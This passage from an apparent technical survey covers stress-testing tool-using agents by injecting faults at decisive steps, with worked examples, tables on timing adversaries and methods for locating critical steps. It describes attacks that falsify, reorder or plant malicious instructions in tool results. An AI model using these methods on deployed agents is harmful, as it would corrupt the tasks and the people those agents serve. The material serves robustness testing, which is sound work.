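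A budget also makes the worst case more realistic. Robust planning without one assumes that every state can go wrong at once. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) describes this as a pessimistic scenario that rarely happens and leads to overly cautious policies. A tester can set the budget from the real fault rate. If each of forty calls fails independently with a 2% chance, 95% of runs have two faults or fewer. Mannor and colleagues give a general formula that also works when the rate varies between steps, but its limit is looser, allowing four faults in this case.

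### A worked example

Suppose a run has ten steps and the adversary can inject one fault. Each step independently has a 0.2 chance of being critical, and is otherwise ordinary. A fault at a critical step lowers the agent's chance of success by 0.6, and a fault at an ordinary step lowers it by 0.1. The adversary can see whether the current step is critical, but not whether later steps will be.

Let Wₙ be the expected damage when n steps remain and the adversary still has its fault. With one step left, it strikes whatever the step is:

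W₁ = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20

With two steps left, it strikes if the current step is critical, since 0.6 is more than 0.20. If the step is ordinary, it waits, since 0.1 is less than 0.20:

W₂ = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.28

The same reasoning holds for every earlier step, so Wₙ = 0.12 + 0.8 × Wₙ₋₁.

| Current step | Steps left after it | Value of keeping the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.53 |
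| 3 | 7 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

For the full ten steps, W₁₀ is about 0.55. A fault at a random step, or at any step chosen in advance, does 0.20 of damage on average, so waiting for a critical step makes a single fault 2.7 times as harmful. W₁₀ is below the maximum of 0.6 only because 11% of runs have no critical step, and in those runs the adversary has to use its fault on an ordinary step at the end.

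The table also shows why a fixed threshold is not ideal. Suppose the adversary unexpectedly meets one step where a fault would do 0.41 of damage. At step 5 it should wait, because keeping the fault is worth 0.44. At step 6 it should use the fault, because keeping it is worth slightly less than 0.40. An adversary with a fixed threshold would make the same choice at both steps.

An adversary that waits for a critical step may still use its fault early. In this example, it does so at step 4 or earlier in 59% of runs, and only 13% of runs reach step 10 with the fault unused. This is because critical steps are equally common throughout the run, so the first one usually comes early. In the refund run, by contrast, the payment is at step 23, and an adversary that knew this would often wait for it. Anyone who wants practice with late faults can't rely on an adversary that seeks damage to provide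 them, and may have to forbid early faults.

### Spreading a budget over time

The recursion assumes a whole number of faults, but an adversary attacking a robot can also choose how hard to push. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of dividing a fixed amount of force. A myopic adversary has the same allowance at every step and uses it to do as much immediate harm as it can. A look-ahead adversary has one allowance for a window of 5 or 10 steps. It simulates the agent through the window, decides how to divide the force, applies the first push and then plans again with what is left.

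The look-ahead adversary did more damage than the myopic one with the same total force. In a simulated moon landing with the smallest budget and a 5-step window, only the look-ahead adversary noticeably reduced the agent's reward, so a test with only the myopic adversary would have made the agent look safe. In one run, the look-ahead adversary stopped pushing the lander sideways after about 270 steps and pushed mainly vertically. The lander, which had already touched down, rose again and hovered until the run ended, burning fuel.

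The advantage of look-ahead shrank when Lee and colleagues raised the fault budget far enough, because both adversaries were then doing nearly all the damage they could. The worked example gives another reason, which is that good moments to inject a fault run out if the damage from several faults simply adds up.

| Faults in ten steps | Damage with best timing | Damage with random timing | Ratio |
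|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.0 |

The totals can exceed 1, so they are best read as lost reward. Good timing matters most when faults are few. A tester who injects faults into 40% of calls gains little from an adversary that times them well.

Lee and colleagues' adversary gets a new budget after each window, so it can't keep any for a moment a hundred steps away. In *ACReL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021), the budget covers the whole run, and the adversary sees how much remains. It makes unlucky events more likely rather than causing faults directly. With a budget of 100, it can make one event 100 times as likely, or two events ten times as likely each, because the factors multiply. It gets some budget back if an event it had made less likely happens.

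Godbout and colleagues proved that an agent which plays perfectly against a perfect adversary with budget η gets the best possible average result over the worst 1/η of its runs. With a budget of 25, for example, those are the worst 4% of runs. An agent that prepares for these runs takes a longer but safer route.

The method was tested in a small grid world, where an agent has to walk around a pool of lava to a goal and moves in a random direction 10% of the time. The adversary could save its budget, but it mostly acted at the beginning because the agent starts right beside the lava. Sometimes it used its whole budget there and failed. With larger budgets it still attacked strongly at the start, but it also learned to make the agent's random moves rarer in the safe middle of the route, which recovered some budget, and then to push the agent towards the lava near the goal. A tester with a whole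 number of faults can't recover any, and would have to give up the early attack to make the late one.

### What changes for language agents

At every step, a game-playing agent's network outputs action probabilities, and often a value estimate, with almost no extra computation. A language model outputs probabilities for tokens, but a strong preference for the next token is little evidence of whether the tool call matters. Group-relative training also doesn't use a separate value model. The adversary therefore has to estimate a fault's damage some other way, and the estimate will contain errors.

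Such errors considerably reduce the expected damage. Suppose the adversary in the worked example can't see which steps are critical and relies on a detector that flags 80% of critical steps but also 20% of ordinary ones. Since ordinary steps are four times as common, only half of the flagged steps are critical. The best strategy is still to strike at the first flagged step, but the expected damage falls from 0.55 to 0.35. That is still better than random timing, so even a rough detector is useful.

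The adversary could instead measure the damage by running the agent from each step several times, with and without the fault. Running eight continuations of each kind from every step of a forty-step task would take 640 continuations and about 13,000 tool calls, and the standard error of each estimate could still be as high as 0.25. The next section describes ways to find the decisive steps with less computation.

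Learning the timing from experience is also much slower. Sun and colleagues trained each of their robot antagonists for 8 million steps. At ten seconds per tool call, a single language agent would need two and a half years to take that many steps, although a developer could run many copies at once.

Faults for tool-using agents are also discrete, so an adversary has to choose from a list of tools and fault types. It can't make a timeout slightly stronger and observe whether the agent does slightly worse, as Lee and colleagues' adversary can with a push. More faults don't always do more damage. *ChronosAttack* (2026) changes only the order in which tool results reach an agent, and measures how often the agent then picks the option the attacker wants. In a shipping task, swapping one pair of results raised that rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 6.7% to 86.7%, but swapping two pairs raised it only to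 60%. Gemini 3.6 Flash chose the attacker's option every time without a swap, and less often with one. A fault budget should therefore be an upper limit, with the adversary free to use fewer faults or none.

Most tests of language agents, including those by Kraishan and by Suresh Babu and Agrawal, don't adapt the timing to the run in this way. *ToolHazard* (2026) hides malicious instructions in tool results at the earliest possible place, the second earliest or a random one, and finds that earlier instructions succeed more often. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that early or frequent changes to the input images were especially harmful to robot agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. Both results suggest that an early fault can do more damage than the worked example implies, because the example assumes that a fault at a critical step does the same damage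 whenever that step occurs.

*Evo-Attacker* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to choose when to falsify the tool results that one language agent in a multi-agent system receives. The model may change at most three results in a run. At each turn, it looks up similar attacks that worked before, then decides whether to falsify the result, gather more information or leave the result alone. It may leave a result alone to save its budget, for instance if the tool call has little to do with the task.

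The adversary learns by group-relative training, with eight rollouts per task. Its reward comes at the end of each rollout and depends mainly on whether the system failed, so it needs no value function. Yan and colleagues averaged the attacked systems' scores over two sets of tasks in each of three areas.

| | Code | Research | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 67.4 | 58.7 | 48.3 |
| Full adversary | 40.9 | 40.1 | 26.0 |
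| Without the step that decides whether to strike | 49.9 | 47.2 | 32.9 |
| Without training | 55.2 | 51.0 | 36.9 |

Yan and colleagues report that without the deciding step, the adversary wasted its budget on agent steps that weren't critical. But the deciding step also produces the reasoning that guides what the false result will contain, so removing it affects more than timing. Each of their three ablations removes one part of the adversary, but none keeps the false results the same while placing them at random, so the share of the damage that comes from timing alone is unknown.

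Training the adversary may not be essential. GPT-4o-mini, with no training for the role, lowered the web score to 24.8, slightly below the score under the trained Qwen3-8B. A developer who can't run thousands of rollouts could ask a capable model at each step whether to inject a fault. The attacked systems all ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may be more robust.

Yan and colleagues' adversary attacks only the agent's observations, and no published equivalent seems to learn when to time out a tool, drop a call or change a record. They also kept the attacked agents fixed, so their results don't show whether an agent would learn to recover by training against such an adversary.

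## How can the decisive steps of a run be found?

Anyone who wants to place a few faults well has to know how much depends on each step. That quantity is the step's criticality, and the most direct way to define it is through the agent's chance of success. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, write V(hₜ) for the probability that the agent completes the task if it carries on from hₜ, which is everything it has done and seen up to step t. The drop at step t is then

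Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

If an agent handles the refund correctly 75% of the time, V is 0.75 before the first step. In a run that fails, V ends at 0, so the drops over the forty steps add up to 0.75. One step may account for nearly all of that, or many steps may each contribute a little. A negative drop means the agent's chance of success rose.

Two quantities often go under the name of criticality, and they can be far apart. Choice criticality is how much depends on the agent's own decision at a step. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measure it as the reward an agent can expect to lose if it acts at random for n steps and then returns to its normal policy. Fault damage is how far a given fault would lower the chance of success. For a single step t:

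choice criticality = V(the agent acts as usual) − V(the agent acts at random)

fault damage = V(nothing goes wrong) − V(fault f strikes)

How much the agent's choice matters at a step (its choice criticality) can differ from how much damage a fault would do there. At step 16 of the refund run, the agent looks up a price. Its choice hardly matters, because if it made some other harmless call, it would look up the price one step later. But a quiet fault that returns $48 at that step can make the whole task fail. At step 23 the choice matters a great deal, since a random call could cancel the order, yet a timeout that stops the refund before it reaches the payment service may require only one retry. Most methods that need little compute estimate choice criticality, so they can suggest where to look for damaging faults but can't replace measuring the damage.

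### Preference gaps, value gaps and entropy

The preference gap that Lin and colleagues used to time their attacks takes almost no computation. Grushin and colleagues checked it against the reward that agents actually lost in Pong and Beamrider, a shooting game. They returned to the same moment of a game many times, made the agent act at random for 1 to 32 steps, and recorded how much reward it lost. For agents that don't output probabilities, they used the gap between the best and worst action values, which are the rewards the agent expects after taking each action.

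The gap was only a weak and noisy indicator of true criticality. In Beamrider, many moments with the largest gaps had a true criticality of about zero when the agent made only a few random moves. In Pong, one agent's gap understated the importance of a range of situations, even though that agent almost always won with close to the maximum score. A policy can evidently perform very well even if its probabilities are not a good guide to how much is at stake.

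The gap can still help narrow the search, even though it is a poor measure of criticality. Grushin and colleagues used it to estimate a safety margin, the number of random actions an agent can take with 95% confidence that its expected loss will stay within a chosen limit. For one Beamrider agent, the lowest 5% of safety margins contained 47% of its losses.

Entropy is a measure of how undecided the agent is:

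H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Entropy is zero if the agent always picks the same action, and highest if all actions are equally likely. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a stand-in for criticality in training. It rewards only the actions taken in high-entropy states, leaves the other steps out of the update, and reports better and more efficient agents as a result. Ranking steps by entropy is roughly the opposite of ranking them by preference gap. A step where the agent is 99% sure has a large preference gap and almost no entropy, so it would be near the top of the list by preference gap and near the bottom by entropy.

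There is some evidence that entropy can help find decisive steps. In *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (2026), 79.2% of the steps identified as forks in an agent's run had higher entropy than the run's average. That figure doesn't measure how many unimportant steps were also above average, and a filter that keeps half the run would do little to narrow the search. *ExpSeek* (2026) compares the entropy of right and wrong steps by web-browsing agents using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.72 for steps that gave a final answer but only 0.62 for the steps leading up to it, because agents often explore several reasonable paths.

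A step can have high entropy even when the choice doesn't affect the outcome. For example, an agent may be equally likely to read the refund policy or the shipping record first, and either order works. An agent can also be confidently wrong at a low-entropy step, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If it misreads the discount rule in every rollout, that step has no entropy and the refund is wrong every time. Leaving such steps out of training could leave the mistake in place. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) examines over 9,000 steps of household tasks in a text environment and finds that reinforcement learning substantially changed even steps that started with very low entropy, though a large change isn't necessarily useful.

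Entropy is also easy to underestimate from a few samples. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) replays three coding runs from 10 points, four to six times each, and finds no variation in the agent's next action at half of those points. But if an agent takes an action 20% of the time, five replays have about a one-in-three chance of missing it.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, ran a much larger test. They took 1,864 runs by two agents, inserted a message meant to help at every step except the last, and let the agent finish. The message might be a critique or a stronger model's suggestion for the next action. Four kinds of message produced about 82,000 continuations. Fourteen uncertainty measures together separated failing runs from successful ones fairly well, with an AUC of up to 0.73, but they were nearly useless for finding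 the step in a failed run where help would do the most good. For one kind of message, the best measure's ranking of the steps had a median correlation of only +0.15 with the measured gains. That total implies roughly one continuation per step and kind of message, so chance probably lowered these correlations somewhat.

The best step also differed among the four kinds of message, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.19. The same may well be true of faults. The worst step for a timeout need not be the worst for a false price, so it makes little sense to rank the steps of a run before choosing the fault.

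### Learning where mistakes are harmless

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, approach the problem from the other side and train a second network to find the steps that don't matter. At each step, this mask network looks at the state and outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent acts normally, and if it outputs 1, a random action replaces the agent's choice. Training pushes the mask to randomise as many steps as it can while keeping the total reward close to what the agent would have earned alone:

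minimise |η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

Here η is the expected total reward. The agent doesn't change. The critical steps are the ones the mask doesn't randomise, and steps can be ranked by the probability that the mask randomises them. The method requires only observations of the agent's states and actions, so it works for agents without a value function.

Cheng and colleagues compared methods by attacking the 10% of steps each method ranked most critical and measuring the percentage-point change in the agent's win rate.

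| Game | StateMask | Action-value gap | Highest state value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −84.9 | −36.2 | −0.4 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (simulated robots) | −35.9 | −28.9 | −14.8 |
| Connect 4 | −35.4 | −22.6 | −26.3 |
| DouDizhu (card game) | −29.9 | −25.2 | −18.6 |
| StarCraft II | −83.0 | −72.0 | −77.3 |

The mask's advantage is large in Pong and modest in StarCraft II. Attacking the states with the highest value did almost nothing in Pong, although Kos and Song had used a value estimate to time their attacks well in the same game. The usefulness of a value estimate seems to depend on the agent and the kind of attack.

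Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the mask may miss important steps whose effects cancel out. If randomising one step loses a point and randomising another wins it back, the total reward stays the same and both steps look unimportant. They also retrained agents from the start of the most critical stretch of each run, which raised win rates by 0.5 to 2.4 points in the four games above other than StarCraft II. *RICE* (2024) later built a training method on the same mask.

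A language agent would need a different version, because a random tool call in a shop's back office does not resemble a real fault. A tester could instead use the network to choose where to inject a particular fault. The network would then learn where that fault is harmless, which is what the tester wants to know, but training it would still take many complete runs.

### Calls that change something

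The simplest rule, which needs no training or probabilities, treats a step as critical if its call changes something outside the agent, such as issuing a refund or cancelling a booking. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that such calls made up 14–18% of steps in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. For each run, it counted how many more or fewer state-changing calls there were than in a successful reference run, did the same for all other calls, and fitted a logistic regression to predict success from the two differences.

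| | Change in the odds of success per state-changing call too many or too few | Change per other call too many or too few |
|---|---|---|
| Shop tasks, three models | −55% to −92% | −1% to −9% |
| Airline tasks, three models | −87% to −96% | −4% to −19% |

An odds reduction of 96% would take an agent from a 75% chance of success to about 11%. But the regression doesn't show that the state-changing step caused the failure, so it supports the rule less strongly than this drop suggests. τ-bench scores the final outcome, so an extra cancellation or a missing refund is nearly a failure by definition, whatever led the agent to it. The count also leaves out what the calls contain, so a run that refunds $48 instead of $84 still has the right number of refunds.

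The drops in the chance of success that Shen, Tang and colleagues measured point to different steps. In their coding runs, 81% of decisive steps only read something and 6% edited a file. A tester who looked only at edits would therefore miss most of the drops, although this doesn't show that reading is especially dangerous, since 75% of all steps were reads. By the time the agent makes a bad edit, it has usually already settled on a wrong explanation of the bug, and its chance of success has already fallen. A coding agent can also undo an edit, whereas a shop may not be able to recover a refund. The rule is therefore a sensible filter for faults that drop or rewrite a call, but a poor one for faults that give the agent false readings.

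### Continuing the run from many prefixes

V can be measured directly by returning to a point in a recorded run, letting the agent continue from there many times, and counting the successes. The tester needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, which a later section covers. Shen, Tang and colleagues did this for a coding agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, with a limit of 100 steps per run. They gave it 150 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, eight times each, and picked failed runs from tasks where it had succeeded between two and six times. Their procedure for each run has five stages:

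1. Start a fresh copy of the environment, repeat the recorded commands, and compare every output with the recording. About a quarter of the runs failed this check, and they dropped those.
2. Run 8 continuations from the start, from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that. Each continuation gets only the steps that the original run had left.
3. Where the success rate falls by at least 0.25 between two neighbouring points, test the midpoint, and keep halving the gap until the drop lies between two consecutive steps.
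4. Raise the number of continuations on both sides of the largest drop to 32.
5. From the first tested point with no successes, run up to 24 continuations to find the point of no return. This is the earliest step from which the true chance of success stays below 15%, by a one-sided 95% confidence bound.

They also tested the steps that language models had marked as the first mistake. In all, the 47 failed runs took 15,576 continuations, or about 331 each.

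The decisive step, meaning the one with the largest drop in the agent's chance of success, came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and the point of no return followed a median of 6 steps later. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned to the wrong part of the code. It succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before that search and in none of 32 from just after. A single step accounted for at least half the loss in 17 of the 47 runs, while in the other 30 the agent's chances fell gradually over several steps. For a second, weaker agent, the decisive step came at a median of 27% of the way through.

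The point of no return is more dependable than the decisive step. When the researchers tested their procedure on simulated curves with known drops, it found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. In 34 of the 47 real runs, the drop they had chosen to confirm shrank as more results came in, and a less thoroughly tested drop that had first looked smaller became the largest. The shrinking step limit also affects which step is identified as decisive. When they repeated the first measurements on 10 runs with the full 100 steps available, the decisive step stayed within three steps of its old position in only 6.

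The curves are still useful. The researchers used them to choose points where restarting the agent should work better than letting it continue, and then restarted it 240 times. It succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

Reading the transcript takes fewer resources but is much less informative. Four language models named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. The chance of success didn't fall at 64 of the 95 marked steps tested. People have similar difficulties. In the multi-agent failures that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault often entered before the step that human annotators had labelled decisive.

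However, the prefix value doesn't drop at a mistake that the agent makes in every rollout. It compares the agent's action with what the same agent does on average, so the chance of success was already low before that step. This may explain why the value didn't fall at some of the marked steps. It is also why the method only works on some tasks. The coding agent solved 77 of the 150 tasks every time and 28 never, and only 21 fell into the band that the researchers used. Injected faults are easier to study in this respect, because a tester can inject them into a task that the agent otherwise always completes.

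### How many continuations are enough?

If the true chance of success is p, the standard error of an estimate from n continuations is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The error in an estimate of p is largest when p is 0.5. The error in a drop is larger, because a drop is the difference between two estimates, each with its own error. The table gives the worst-case error and the resources needed to test the point before each of the refund run's forty steps.

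| Continuations per point | Standard error of V | Standard error of a drop | Total continuations | Total tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 320 | about 6,600 |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 1,280 | about 26,000 |
| 128 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 5,120 | about 105,000 |

With 8 continuations, a real drop of 0.25 is no larger than the noise. Searching for the largest drop makes it even harder to tell a real drop from noise. If V were 0.5 at all forty points, so that no step mattered, chance alone would typically produce a largest apparent drop of about 0.5. A tester should therefore confirm any drop using only new continuations. Adding new continuations to the old sample, as Shen, Tang and colleagues did, leaves some of the original chance error in the estimate.

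Running the same number of continuations from every point is wasteful, because a point from which the agent always succeeds needs fewer than one from which it succeeds half the time. Grushin and colleagues recalculate the error after each trial and stop once it is small enough and they have run a minimum number of trials.

### Separating an effect from a lucky retry

A step can also look decisive because the agent got a second chance. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) tries three replacements for a step in a failed run and holds the step responsible if any of them leads to success. If the agent would succeed from that point 30% of the time anyway, three replacements that make no difference would still produce at least one success 66% of the time. On three of the paper's four sets of tasks, a model also predicted the outcome instead of the agent carrying out the rest of the run.

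*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test to choose training data, but always lets the agent finish the run. The method starts from failed runs of an 8-billion-parameter research agent. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternatives to the agent's action and scores all six from 0 to 1. A step becomes a candidate if the agent's action scores below 0.45 and an alternative scores above 0.65. The small agent then continues from each high-scoring alternative, and the step counts as verified if the run succeeds. Training teaches the agent to prefer the successful alternative to its own failed action.

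This raised the agent's score on GAIA-Text-103, a set of research questions, by 37% relative to the same agent before this training, and by 26% on a second set, while using only 16% of the steps. It also beat, by at least 5 points, a method that trained on the same kind of scores at every step without checking them. Selecting and verifying steps evidently helped, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The verification has the same weakness as CausalFlow's. If the agent had a 30% chance of succeeding unaided, at least one of five useless alternatives would pass 83% of the time, so some of the verified steps may not have been critical.

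*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compares a model's proposed fix with a placebo. It returns to the step the model chose, carries out the model's replacement action, and lets the agent continue five times. For the placebo, it returns to the same step, repeats the agent's original action, and lets the agent continue another five times. The score is the success rate with the replacement action minus the success rate with the placebo. The test used 62 failures in a simulated back office for an online shop, where the agents rarely recovered by themselves (3.5% of the time on average). The best of 13 models chose steps and replacement actions that raised success by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo.

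This is consistent with the poor results of the models that read coding transcripts, because the tasks differ. A repair can work at any of several steps, as long as it comes before the damage becomes permanent, whereas the largest drop in V is at a single step. Canale and Soulis also chose failures that the agent tended to repeat on fresh attempts, where its chance of success was low from the start and V had little room to fall.

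For injected faults, the placebo is a continuation from the same point without the fault. *AgenTracer* (2025) corrupts an action in a successful run and treats that step as the decisive error by construction, but the fault doesn't always cause a failure that follows it. *Before the Fall* searches for a minimal failing prefix, the shortest opening part of a run after which the agent is clearly more likely to fail than it was at the start. This method is related to the prefix-value curve but simpler, and it allows for there being no such prefix.

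| | Failures without an injected fault | Failures after a mild injected fault |
|---|---|---|
| A failing prefix found within the run | 13 | 7 |
| Agent already likely to fail from the start | 5 | 20 |
| Results too unstable to tell | 7 | 23 |
| Total | 25 | 50 |

The mild faults altered evidence, memory or arguments without directly breaking anything. The replays could locate a point where the agent's chances of success had clearly worsened in only 7 of the 50 failed runs, so a tester who blamed the fault for all 50 failures would have been badly wrong. The agents were older, small models running on a single graphics processor, and stronger agents would probably fail from the start less often.

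### Filter cheaply, then verify

These results suggest a procedure for placing a fault, here a refund-shop call that the software silently drops.

1. Choose the fault before ranking the steps, and run the task several times without it. If the agent nearly always fails, the fault has nothing left to damage.
2. Record a successful run and list the steps where this fault could matter. For a dropped call, these are the 13 steps that change the shop's records or contact the customer. For a false reading, they are the lookups whose results the agent uses later.
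3. Add a few steps at random from the rest of the run. Grushin and colleagues sampled ordinary moments as well as high-scoring ones for the same reason, which is to catch critical steps that the filter misses.
4. At each candidate step, run 8 continuations with the fault and 8 without it.
5. Take the three steps with the largest differences and run 32 new continuations of each kind. Use only these to estimate the damage.

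With three random steps added, the procedure takes 448 continuations and about 6,000 tool calls. Testing all forty steps with 32 continuations of each kind would take 2,560 continuations and about 52,000 tool calls. The final estimates have a standard error of up to 0.13, so the procedure can detect a fault that halves the agent's chance of success but not one that lowers it by a few percentage points.

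The step number applies only to the recorded run, so the tester should turn the result into a condition, such as "the first refund call after the stock lookup", and check it on a few other runs. The tester can also use the measurements to train a filter that needs less compute. Li, Duan and colleagues found that no single uncertainty measure located the right step, but a model trained on all fourteen measures and the measured outcomes raised scores by 7.8 points on average when used to decide whether and where to help.

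The values also go out of date as the agent learns, because V is specific to one agent. Once training has taught the agent to read the refund back, a dropped call at step 23 may do little harm, and a lost message to the customer may become the worst fault in the run. Li, Zeng and colleagues collected new failures from the updated agent before a second round of training. A developer who uses measured criticality to place faults would likewise have to repeat the measurements on the updated agent.

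## How do errors compound, and does an early or a late fault do more harm?

The harm from a fault depends on what happens to the resulting error during the rest of the run. The simplest model treats the steps as independent. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time.

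Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to s:

n = ln s / ln p

With 99% per-step accuracy, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and with 99.9% accuracy it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. This assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

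Under those assumptions, the timing of an injected fault makes no difference. A forced mistake lowers the chance of success from 37% to zero, whether it comes at step 10 or step 95. Unlike the formula, real agents repair many of their errors, so a run with a mistake can still succeed. But they are also more likely to make a mistake after an earlier one, so the damage can grow. Whether an early or a late fault is worse depends largely on which of these effects is stronger.

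### How often agents repair their errors

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied 1,403 naturally occurring errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks. Two language models marked where each error began and where the agent corrected it, if it did, and three researchers checked every label. The agents corrected 725 of the errors (52%) without outside help.

Agents repaired 55% of their errors on desktop tasks, in a median of two steps, and 33% on web tasks, in a median of three. A few repairs took much longer, up to 78 steps on desktop tasks and 48 on web tasks. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 66%.

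Repairing only some errors seems to help little. Agents completed 60% of runs in which they repaired every error, 18% of those in which they repaired some, and 21% of those in which they repaired none. Task difficulty may explain part of this difference, since hard tasks make both unrepaired errors and failure more likely. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises the same concern about methods that predict failure from runs of many tasks.

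### Errors that lead to more errors

To test whether mistakes cause further mistakes, Sinha and colleagues used a task that requires no planning. They gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had gone wrong in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

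The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a set containing a chosen share of errors, and checked its addition at turn 100. They scored only the new addition, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total still got full marks. When the history was entirely correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the conversation was not the problem. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will also continue a pattern of mistakes, and they found that larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning.

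Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Most current agents reason before acting, so self-conditioning is probably weaker in them than in the models that answered directly. But recovery is unusually easy in the addition task, because the original words and numbers stay in view and a model can recalculate the total from the beginning. An agent that has already paid out a $48 refund can't start again as easily.

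Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from more realistic tasks and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on research questions, 33% on web shopping and 48% on household tasks. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct in such runs is subjective. Their controlled experiment varied the number of wrong earlier answers but not their positions, so it can't show whether an early error is worse than a late one.

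Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for a similar tendency in tool use, using data from 22 models that had each attempted the 108 Toolathlon tasks three times. Lee focused on 515 model-task pairs that had both successful and failed runs. Lee counted a call as off the usual path if at most half of the successful runs on that task had used the same tool. After one such call, the chance that the next call would also be off the path rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%.

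The effect on the next call is large, but it may not last. If each call depended only on the one before it, the influence of a single off-path call would fall to about 5 points after two calls and 1 point after three. The estimate may also include some harmless behaviour, since an agent that reads five files with an unusual tool makes five off-path calls in a row even if nothing is wrong. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved difference between runs could cause both the deviations and the failures.

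### A model with three states

A small model can combine repair with lasting damage. At any step, the agent is in one of three states:

- **On track:** the run contains no error that matters.
- **Contaminated:** the run contains an error that the agent can still repair.
- **Lost:** the agent can no longer complete the task.

At each step, an agent that is on track becomes contaminated with probability e, the error rate. A contaminated agent gets back on track with probability r, the recovery rate, or becomes lost with probability q, the lock-in rate. The run succeeds if the agent is on track at the end.

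Suppose first that no error is permanent, so q is zero. Let A(n) be the chance of success for an agent that is on track with n steps left, and C(n) the same chance for a contaminated agent. Then

A(n) = (1 − e) A(n − 1) + e C(n − 1)

C(n) = r A(n − 1) + (1 − r) C(n − 1)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

A(n) − C(n) = (1 − e − r) [A(n − 1) − C(n − 1)]

With no steps left, an agent that is on track has succeeded and a contaminated one has failed, so the difference is 1. With n steps left it is therefore (1 − e − r)ⁿ. A forced fault only makes things worse if the agent was on track, so in a run of T steps

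harm of a fault at step t = P(on track at step t) × (1 − e − r)ᵀ⁻ᵗ

With an error rate of 0.01 and a recovery rate of 0.1, the harm from a fault shrinks by 11% with each step that follows, so it halves about every six steps. Without an injected fault, a 100-step run succeeds 91% of the time. A fault at step 10 barely changes that rate, because the agent has 90 steps to recover. A fault at step 95 lowers it to 40%.

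If the lock-in rate is also 0.1, a contaminated agent is as likely to become lost as to recover, so about half of early faults are fatal. In general, the agent repairs about r / (r + q) of early faults. The table gives the chance of success after one forced fault.

| Step of the fault | No lock-in | Lock-in rate 0.1 | Lock-in rate 0.1, and an unrepaired error at the end does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
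| No forced fault | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 80 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 90 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 95 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 99 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.57 |

Without lock-in, a fault at step 95 does far more harm than one at step 10. With lock-in, the gap is much narrower, with a harm of 0.39 for the late fault and 0.28 for the early one. Early faults do more harm in the last column, which applies when an error matters only if it has time to cause something permanent. For example, if the refund agent misreads the stock level after placing the replacement order and checking the records, the customer still gets the right items.

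Whether an early or a late fault does more harm therefore depends on the recovery rate, the lock-in rate, the number of steps left, and whether an unrepaired error spoils the result.

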